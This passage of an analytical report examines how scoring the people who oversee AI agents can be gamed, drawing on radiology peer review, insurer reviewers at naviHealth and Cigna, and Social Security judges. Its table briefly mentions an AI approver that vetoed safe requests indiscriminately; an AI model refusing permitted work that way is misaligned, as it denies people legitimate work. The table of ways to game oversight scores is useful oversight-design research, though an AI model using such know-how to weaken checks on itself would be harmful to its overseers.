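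Bevan and Hood suggest reducing gaming by making the timing and details of checks unpredictable, auditing the underlying data and sending inspectors to visit in person. They compare unpredictable checks to speed cameras, because drivers may know where a camera is but not whether it is on. They report no trials of these proposals, though inspectors' visits did uncover much of the gaming described above. An organisation could tell overseers that it scores incidents, planted cases and written reasons, but choose at random which one counts each month.

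### Radiologists who score each other

Scores from colleagues create a different kind of pressure. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology (ACR), radiologists score each other's earlier readings of scans. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* describes the current scale. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees, 2 means an understandable miss, and 3 means the first radiologist should have got it right.

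Such reviews find few serious errors. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* contrasts this with blinded studies, in which radiologists sometimes disagreed about 30% of cases or more. Some critics blame a reluctance to criticise colleagues, but the paper offers less worrying explanations. Most disagreements concern an abnormality that the first reader missed, and ordinary practice includes fewer abnormal scans than research studies do, so its reviewers have fewer errors to find. Researchers also ask about a wider range of findings than an ordinary report covers.

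Agreement can also be high in programmes that don't grade people. An American Roentgen Ray Society abstract (ARRS, 2024) covered 66,678 cases flagged for possible peer learning, a newer kind of review without grades. Reviewers had marked 64,870 of them (97%) as agreeing with the report. This makes it harder to attribute all of RADPEER's low error rates to fear of harming a colleague. A direct test would be to have some reviewers check the same scans without knowing whose report they were reviewing or that a score would follow.

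The scores are also inconsistent. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialists used an older version of the scale to rate the same set of discrepancies. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.11. It rose to 0.20 when the researchers compared only whether each rating was high enough to trigger further review. A radiologist's record could therefore depend heavily on who reviewed their work.

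Many radiologists also disliked the system. They found it awkward to score their peers and worried about their relationships and job security, according to Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*. The same article reports a survey in which most practising radiologists had moved to peer learning. In these programmes, radiologists look for instructive cases and discuss them without numerical grades, separately from any assessment of competence. Hospitals are free to switch because no accreditation rule requires scored review, according to ACR's *Peer Learning FAQs*.

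Health Imaging reports that a programme reviewed more than 9,000 readings and found 176 significant discrepancies, spread over 139 radiologists. The researchers took this as a sign that everyone needs to learn, not just a few bad radiologists, which is one argument for peer learning. But 176 errors would be spread widely even if skill varied a great deal, provided that reviewers had checked only a few readings by each person. The study of veterans' hospitals described earlier had far more cases per radiologist and did find large differences in skill.

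Of the radiologists in that programme who answered a survey, 85% agreed with the reviewer's correction and 88% wanted the programme to continue. Those figures show that people will accept feedback, but they don't measure whether people make fewer mistakes afterwards. An organisation that dropped scores would also lose a way to find its weakest overseers. ACR's *RADPEER* announces a replacement programme that combines peer review and peer learning. Combining them could bring back radiologists' reluctance to offer cases for discussion if they suspect that a case will count against someone.

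### Scoring outcomes, procedures or consistency

Scoring requires someone to judge each decision, and people judge decisions partly by how they turned out. Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) tested this by describing medical decisions and gambles to participants, along with what the decision-maker had known at the time. Participants rated the same thinking as better when the result was good, even though those who were asked said the result should not affect their ratings.

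An auditor who knows that an approved action did harm will tend to find the approval careless. Suppose an overseer approves 1,000 requests that each have a 1% chance of doing harm. If the rule is to veto only requests with more than a 2% chance, every approval is correct, yet about ten will lead to harm. The organisation can protect the overseer by showing auditors only what the overseer saw, and by mixing approvals that led to harm with ones that did not.

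People can also be held accountable for how they decide instead of for what happens. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people put less additional money into a failing product if they expected others to evaluate their decision process. But accountability for outcomes worked better in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), in which Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand participants in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning, however, led people to share more useful knowledge with others.

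The forecasters eventually learned the answer to each question, whereas overseers rarely learn whether a request was dangerous. Scoring the procedure is therefore more attractive for approvals than it was in the tournament, but overseers can game it. An overseer who must open every script can do so without reading it, and one who must give a reason can copy the agent's explanation.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that both outcomes and answer keys are poor measures of decision quality. An outcome depends partly on luck. An answer key is expensive, and experts may disagree about what belongs in it. Helzner instead proposes to measure whether someone's choices respond consistently to probabilities and stakes. For an overseer choosing between a veto and an approval, the model becomes:

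chance of a veto = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × D))

D is how much better a veto is than an approval, judged by the overseer's own beliefs and values, and s is how sensitive the overseer is to that difference. If approving a harmful request is 50 times as bad as vetoing a harmless one, as before, then D is 51p − 1, where p is the probability that the request does harm. The table shows the chance of a veto for different values of s.

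| Sensitivity, s | Harm probability 0.2% | Harm probability 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 82% |
| 5 | 1% | Over 99% |

An overseer with a sensitivity of 0 chooses at random, while one with very high sensitivity almost always picks the option that seems better. In simulations, Helzner could estimate sensitivity well, but could learn little from a person's choices about their beliefs and values separately. Helzner also tried the method on two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which handled insurance claims and bets on urns. Changing the setting that controls how random their answers are detectably changed sensitivity in two of the four combinations of model and task.

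The main weakness of consistency scores for oversight is that an overseer can be consistently wrong. An overseer who believes that deleting backups is harmless will approve every such request and may get an excellent score. Helzner acknowledges that consistency and agreement with an answer key don't always go together. A consistency test could still identify inattentive overseers with little effort. For example, an attentive overseer should be more willing to veto a command on a live customer database than the same command on a test copy.

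### The cheapest way to raise each score

The next table lists ways an overseer could improve each of six possible scores without overseeing any better. "Measured" means someone has observed the behaviour or tested the countermeasure, usually in another field. "Inferred" means the entry follows from theory or related findings.

| Score | Cheapest way to raise it | Best known countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
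| Few incidents after approval | Veto anything unusual or avoid difficult requests (measured: surgeons avoided sicker patients) | Route requests at random and charge for every veto (inferred) |
| High veto rate | Veto more safe requests (inferred) | Test overseers on safe twins of dangerous requests (measured: twins exposed indiscriminate vetoes by an AI approver) |
| Speed | Approve without opening the files (inferred) | Pay nothing for speed and limit the size of the queue (inferred) |
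| Agreement with auditors | Guess what the auditor will say, or lobby the auditor (inferred, though moderators have described lobbying) | Have experts settle the answers beforehand, without knowing whose decisions they will judge (inferred) |
| Planted cases caught | Look mainly for the kinds of danger that are usually planted (measured: students searching for letters did this) | Vary the planted cases and run separate covert tests (inferred, although covert tests have confirmed that airport scores have some validity) |
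| Accurate stated probabilities | Copy the risk estimate that the system displays (measured: a football forecaster came second by copying bookmakers) | Score only the improvement on the displayed estimate (inferred) |

Overseers who state probabilities can also exaggerate the risk of a doubtful request to get it vetoed, unless the organisation releases or replays some vetoed actions.

Combining two scores can reduce what an overseer gains from gaming either one. For example, vetoing everything unusual lowers the number of incidents but raises the veto rate on safe twins. The combination does not help with work that neither score covers, such as warning colleagues about a new kind of attack.

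It also helps to keep one measure out of the score. English hospitals reported their own waiting times but didn't control patients' answers to the survey, so the gap between the two exposed a problem with the official figures. An organisation could run covert tests that have no consequences for individual overseers. If scores on planted cases rose from 60% to 90% while the share of covert tests caught stayed at 50%, the overseers would probably have learned to recognise the planted cases rather than become better at spotting danger.

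## Reported cases of reviewers working to a number

Some of the clearest accounts of pressure to meet a metric among people who review software's decisions come from journalists and lawsuits, and two of them concern US health insurers. As in the Medicare programme described at the start, a reviewer who signs a refusal to pay for care is like an overseer who approves a risky action, and one who keeps paying against the software's advice is like an overseer who vetoes it.

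### naviHealth: within 1% of a prediction

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, manages nursing-home care for people in private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of 6 million others and predicts how long they will need to stay. Case managers gather the records, run the software and recommend either more care or an end to payment. A company doctor makes the final decision.

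In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, described internal documents on how naviHealth judged its case managers, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. In 2022 case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the software predicted, and in 2023 the target narrowed to less than 1%. The target applied to patients' combined stays, so if the software predicted 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

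That left little room for disagreement. Suppose a case manager has 27 patients, as one did, and the software predicts 17 days for each. The total is 459 days, which leaves 4.6 days to spare. One patient who needs five more days of intravenous antibiotics would push the case manager over the target unless others left early. The 2023 target also counted "short stays", some of which end because the patient has to go back to hospital. If the prediction for such a patient stayed in the total, the return to hospital would have improved the case manager's score.

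Former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this target and paperwork deadlines. She and two other former case managers told STAT that most of their requests for longer stays failed, if they dared to make them. Some of the pressure predated these targets. In 2021 staff complained that company doctors had cut off patients who still needed intravenous drugs. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

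A score like this rewards people for agreeing with the software they are supposed to check. Overseer A, who approves everything, would get a perfect score, and every correct veto would count against Overseer B.

UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors make these decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the 1% target was one of several performance measures. If someone missed it, supervisors looked into the reasons. One former care coordinator supported using predictions because patients generally want to go home and face fewer infections there. The target did not fully control what happened, since one group of case managers met it early in 2023 but exceeded it in the summer.

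Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Their remaining claims are that the company broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The order does not settle whether nH Predict was used to decide coverage. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

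Since 2024, Medicare rules have required private Medicare plans to consider each patient's circumstances and have barred them from ending nursing-home care based on a software prediction alone.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per refusal

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PxDx at another insurer, Cigna. For each test or procedure, the software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list that Cigna accepts. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to refuse. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

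According to Cigna's records, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They took an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

The scorecard probably wasn't the main reason for the speed. Cigna had designed the process so that doctors could refuse claims in bulk, and they could have done so just as quickly if nobody had counted. The evidence of pressure is stronger for cases that doctors reviewed one at a time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Debby Day had worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years when her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. In one case, a newborn needed an evaluation for epilepsy, but a nurse had listed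 the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake and prevented an almost certain refusal, but a score for speed would have counted only the time she spent on it.

An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that doctors did not read the files, but it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, said the system identified claims that the company had a right to refuse. At least one refusal was a mistake, because an independent reviewer later found that the patient had needed the $350 vitamin D test Cigna would not pay for. Someone would have to review a random sample of refusals to estimate how common such mistakes were. Appeals could not provide that estimate, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

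Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also said that doctors examine claims before rejecting them, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care, since they take place after treatment. In its 2025 answer to a lawsuit in California, Cigna denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal law on employee benefits.

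The judge in that case has dismissed some of the claims. Two named plaintiffs remain, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August. Later that month, both sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider group. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) also mentions a parallel lawsuit in Connecticut and the previously set trial date of 30 November 2027.

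### Social Security judges: 500 to 700 decisions a year

The US Social Security Administration employs about 1,400 administrative law judges, who decide claims for disability benefits. In October 2007, to reduce a backlog, the chief judge set each judge a goal of 500 to 700 decisions a year. At the time, 44% were deciding at least 500. By 2010, 59% met or exceeded the goal.

The judges' union sued, arguing that the goal was really a quota, enforced through discipline, and that it pushed judges towards awarding benefits. Posner (2015) explains the reasoning in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*. A claimant can challenge a refusal in court, but nobody can appeal an award, so a judge has to write a refusal more carefully, which takes longer. The Associated Press reported the union's claim that judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have refused (Ohlemacher,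 2013, *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'*). The agency said the number was a productivity goal.

A made-up example shows how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a judge works 2,000 hours a year and spends 3 hours on each award and 5 on each refusal. A judge who decides 400 cases has time to refuse all of them if the evidence requires it. One who decides 500 can refuse at most half, and one who decides 600 can refuse at most a sixth.

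The judges who decided the most cases awarded benefits more often, as Posner acknowledges. But that could happen without a quota, since judges inclined to award benefits will finish more cases if awards are quicker than denials. Comparing the same judges before and after October 2007 would be a better test.

Unusually high or low award rates can also attract scrutiny. Around 2010, judges' rates ranged from 8.6% to 99.7%. Judges have discretion, though, and claimants differ in age, education and access to work from one hearing office to another. Some offices also made exceptions to the normal rotation of cases. This makes the rates harder to compare than those of bail judges who receive cases at random.

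The appeals court ruled against the union in 2015, which left the goal in place. Posner wrote that the argument would have had merit if the agency had wanted more awards, but that the law the union relied on doesn't cover the unintended effects of a genuine production quota. He compared the judges to poultry workers whose conveyor belt speeds up. A more extreme rule, such as a 15-minute limit on hearings, might violate the constitutional right to a fair process. A second judge, Kenneth Ripple, agreed with the result but doubted that courts should have to decide whether an agency had set a quota in good faith.

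In this case the quicker decision was to award benefits, whereas at Cigna it was to refuse payment. Pressure for speed favours whichever decision takes less work. For overseers of AI agents, that is usually approval, which takes one click. Users of coding agents already approve nearly every prompt, and a quota would push overseers further towards approval, especially if they had to give reasons only for vetoes.

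### How far these cases can be generalised

Reports like these can show that a score distorted some decisions, and how. The naviHealth documents give the exact target, and people who worked under it describe what they did to meet it. The reports are much weaker evidence of how often this happened. STAT interviewed three former employees for its article on the 1% target, while UnitedHealth told the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota that thousands of current and former staff had been involved in decisions to end coverage. Those interviewed may also be unrepresentative, because people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter and reporters look for striking examples.

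The lawsuit's best-known statistic, the "90% error rate" often attributed to nH Predict, has a similar problem. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of refusals were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, successful appeals cover about 0.18% of refusals, and the figures don't show how many of the rest were wrong.

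It's also hard to tell what would have happened without the score. The court cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the company introduced the contractor and the software together, and the targets for case managers that STAT reported date from 2022 and 2023, so we can't tell from the increase what effect the targets had. The personnel records UnitedHealth has to produce may allow a better comparison, such as whether the same case managers requested fewer extensions for similar patients after the target narrowed from 3% to 1%.

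### France's ban on comparing judges

A French justice reform of March 2019 bans anyone from reusing the identities of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. The ban accompanied plans to publish court decisions online in bulk, which would have made such comparisons much easier.

France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban. It accepted that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage people to choose courts strategically, which could distort the working of justice. There is also a statistical reason for caution, because French judges often decide in panels that issue a single judgment without recording dissent, and a judge's name on that judgment doesn't show how the judge voted. Individual scores were imprecise even for the US bail judges, who decide alone.

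The main argument against the ban is that differences between judges affect people's lives even if no one is allowed to measure them. A study like the one that compared US bail judges with an algorithm would probably be illegal if it used French judges' identities. Experienced lawyers will still know which judges are strict, while their clients and the public have no way to check.

The ban also restricts outsiders more than managers, since the French judiciary still evaluates its own members. In the insurance cases, managers used the numbers to pressure reviewers, and outsiders used them to expose the practice. A similar ban for insurers might have stopped ProPublica from publishing the doctors' totals while allowing Cigna to keep sending scorecards.

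### EU rules on scoring workers

No such ban covers people who oversee AI agents, but two EU laws limit how employers can score them. The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and must assign competent people to oversee it. An employer that used a language model to audit approvals and score overseers would therefore have to assign people to oversee that model. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year delayed them to 2 December 2027.

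A simple count of the planted requests each person caught probably falls outside the AI Act, because the law doesn't treat basic calculations as AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would still apply, as it does to any score linked to an identifiable person. An employer that keeps an approval log for security needs a legal basis to also use it to rank staff, has to tell them about it, and may collect and keep only the data it needs. Airport screeners needed hundreds of planted images for a dependable score, which is a reason to keep test results for months but not to record everything an overseer does on screen. The employer can tell overseers that some requests are tests without revealing which ones.

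The GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect a person, such as dismissal. A manager's signature does not lift the restriction if the manager has no real influence on the result. An employer that dismissed low-scoring overseers in batches, the way Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals, would have trouble showing that a person had made the decisions.
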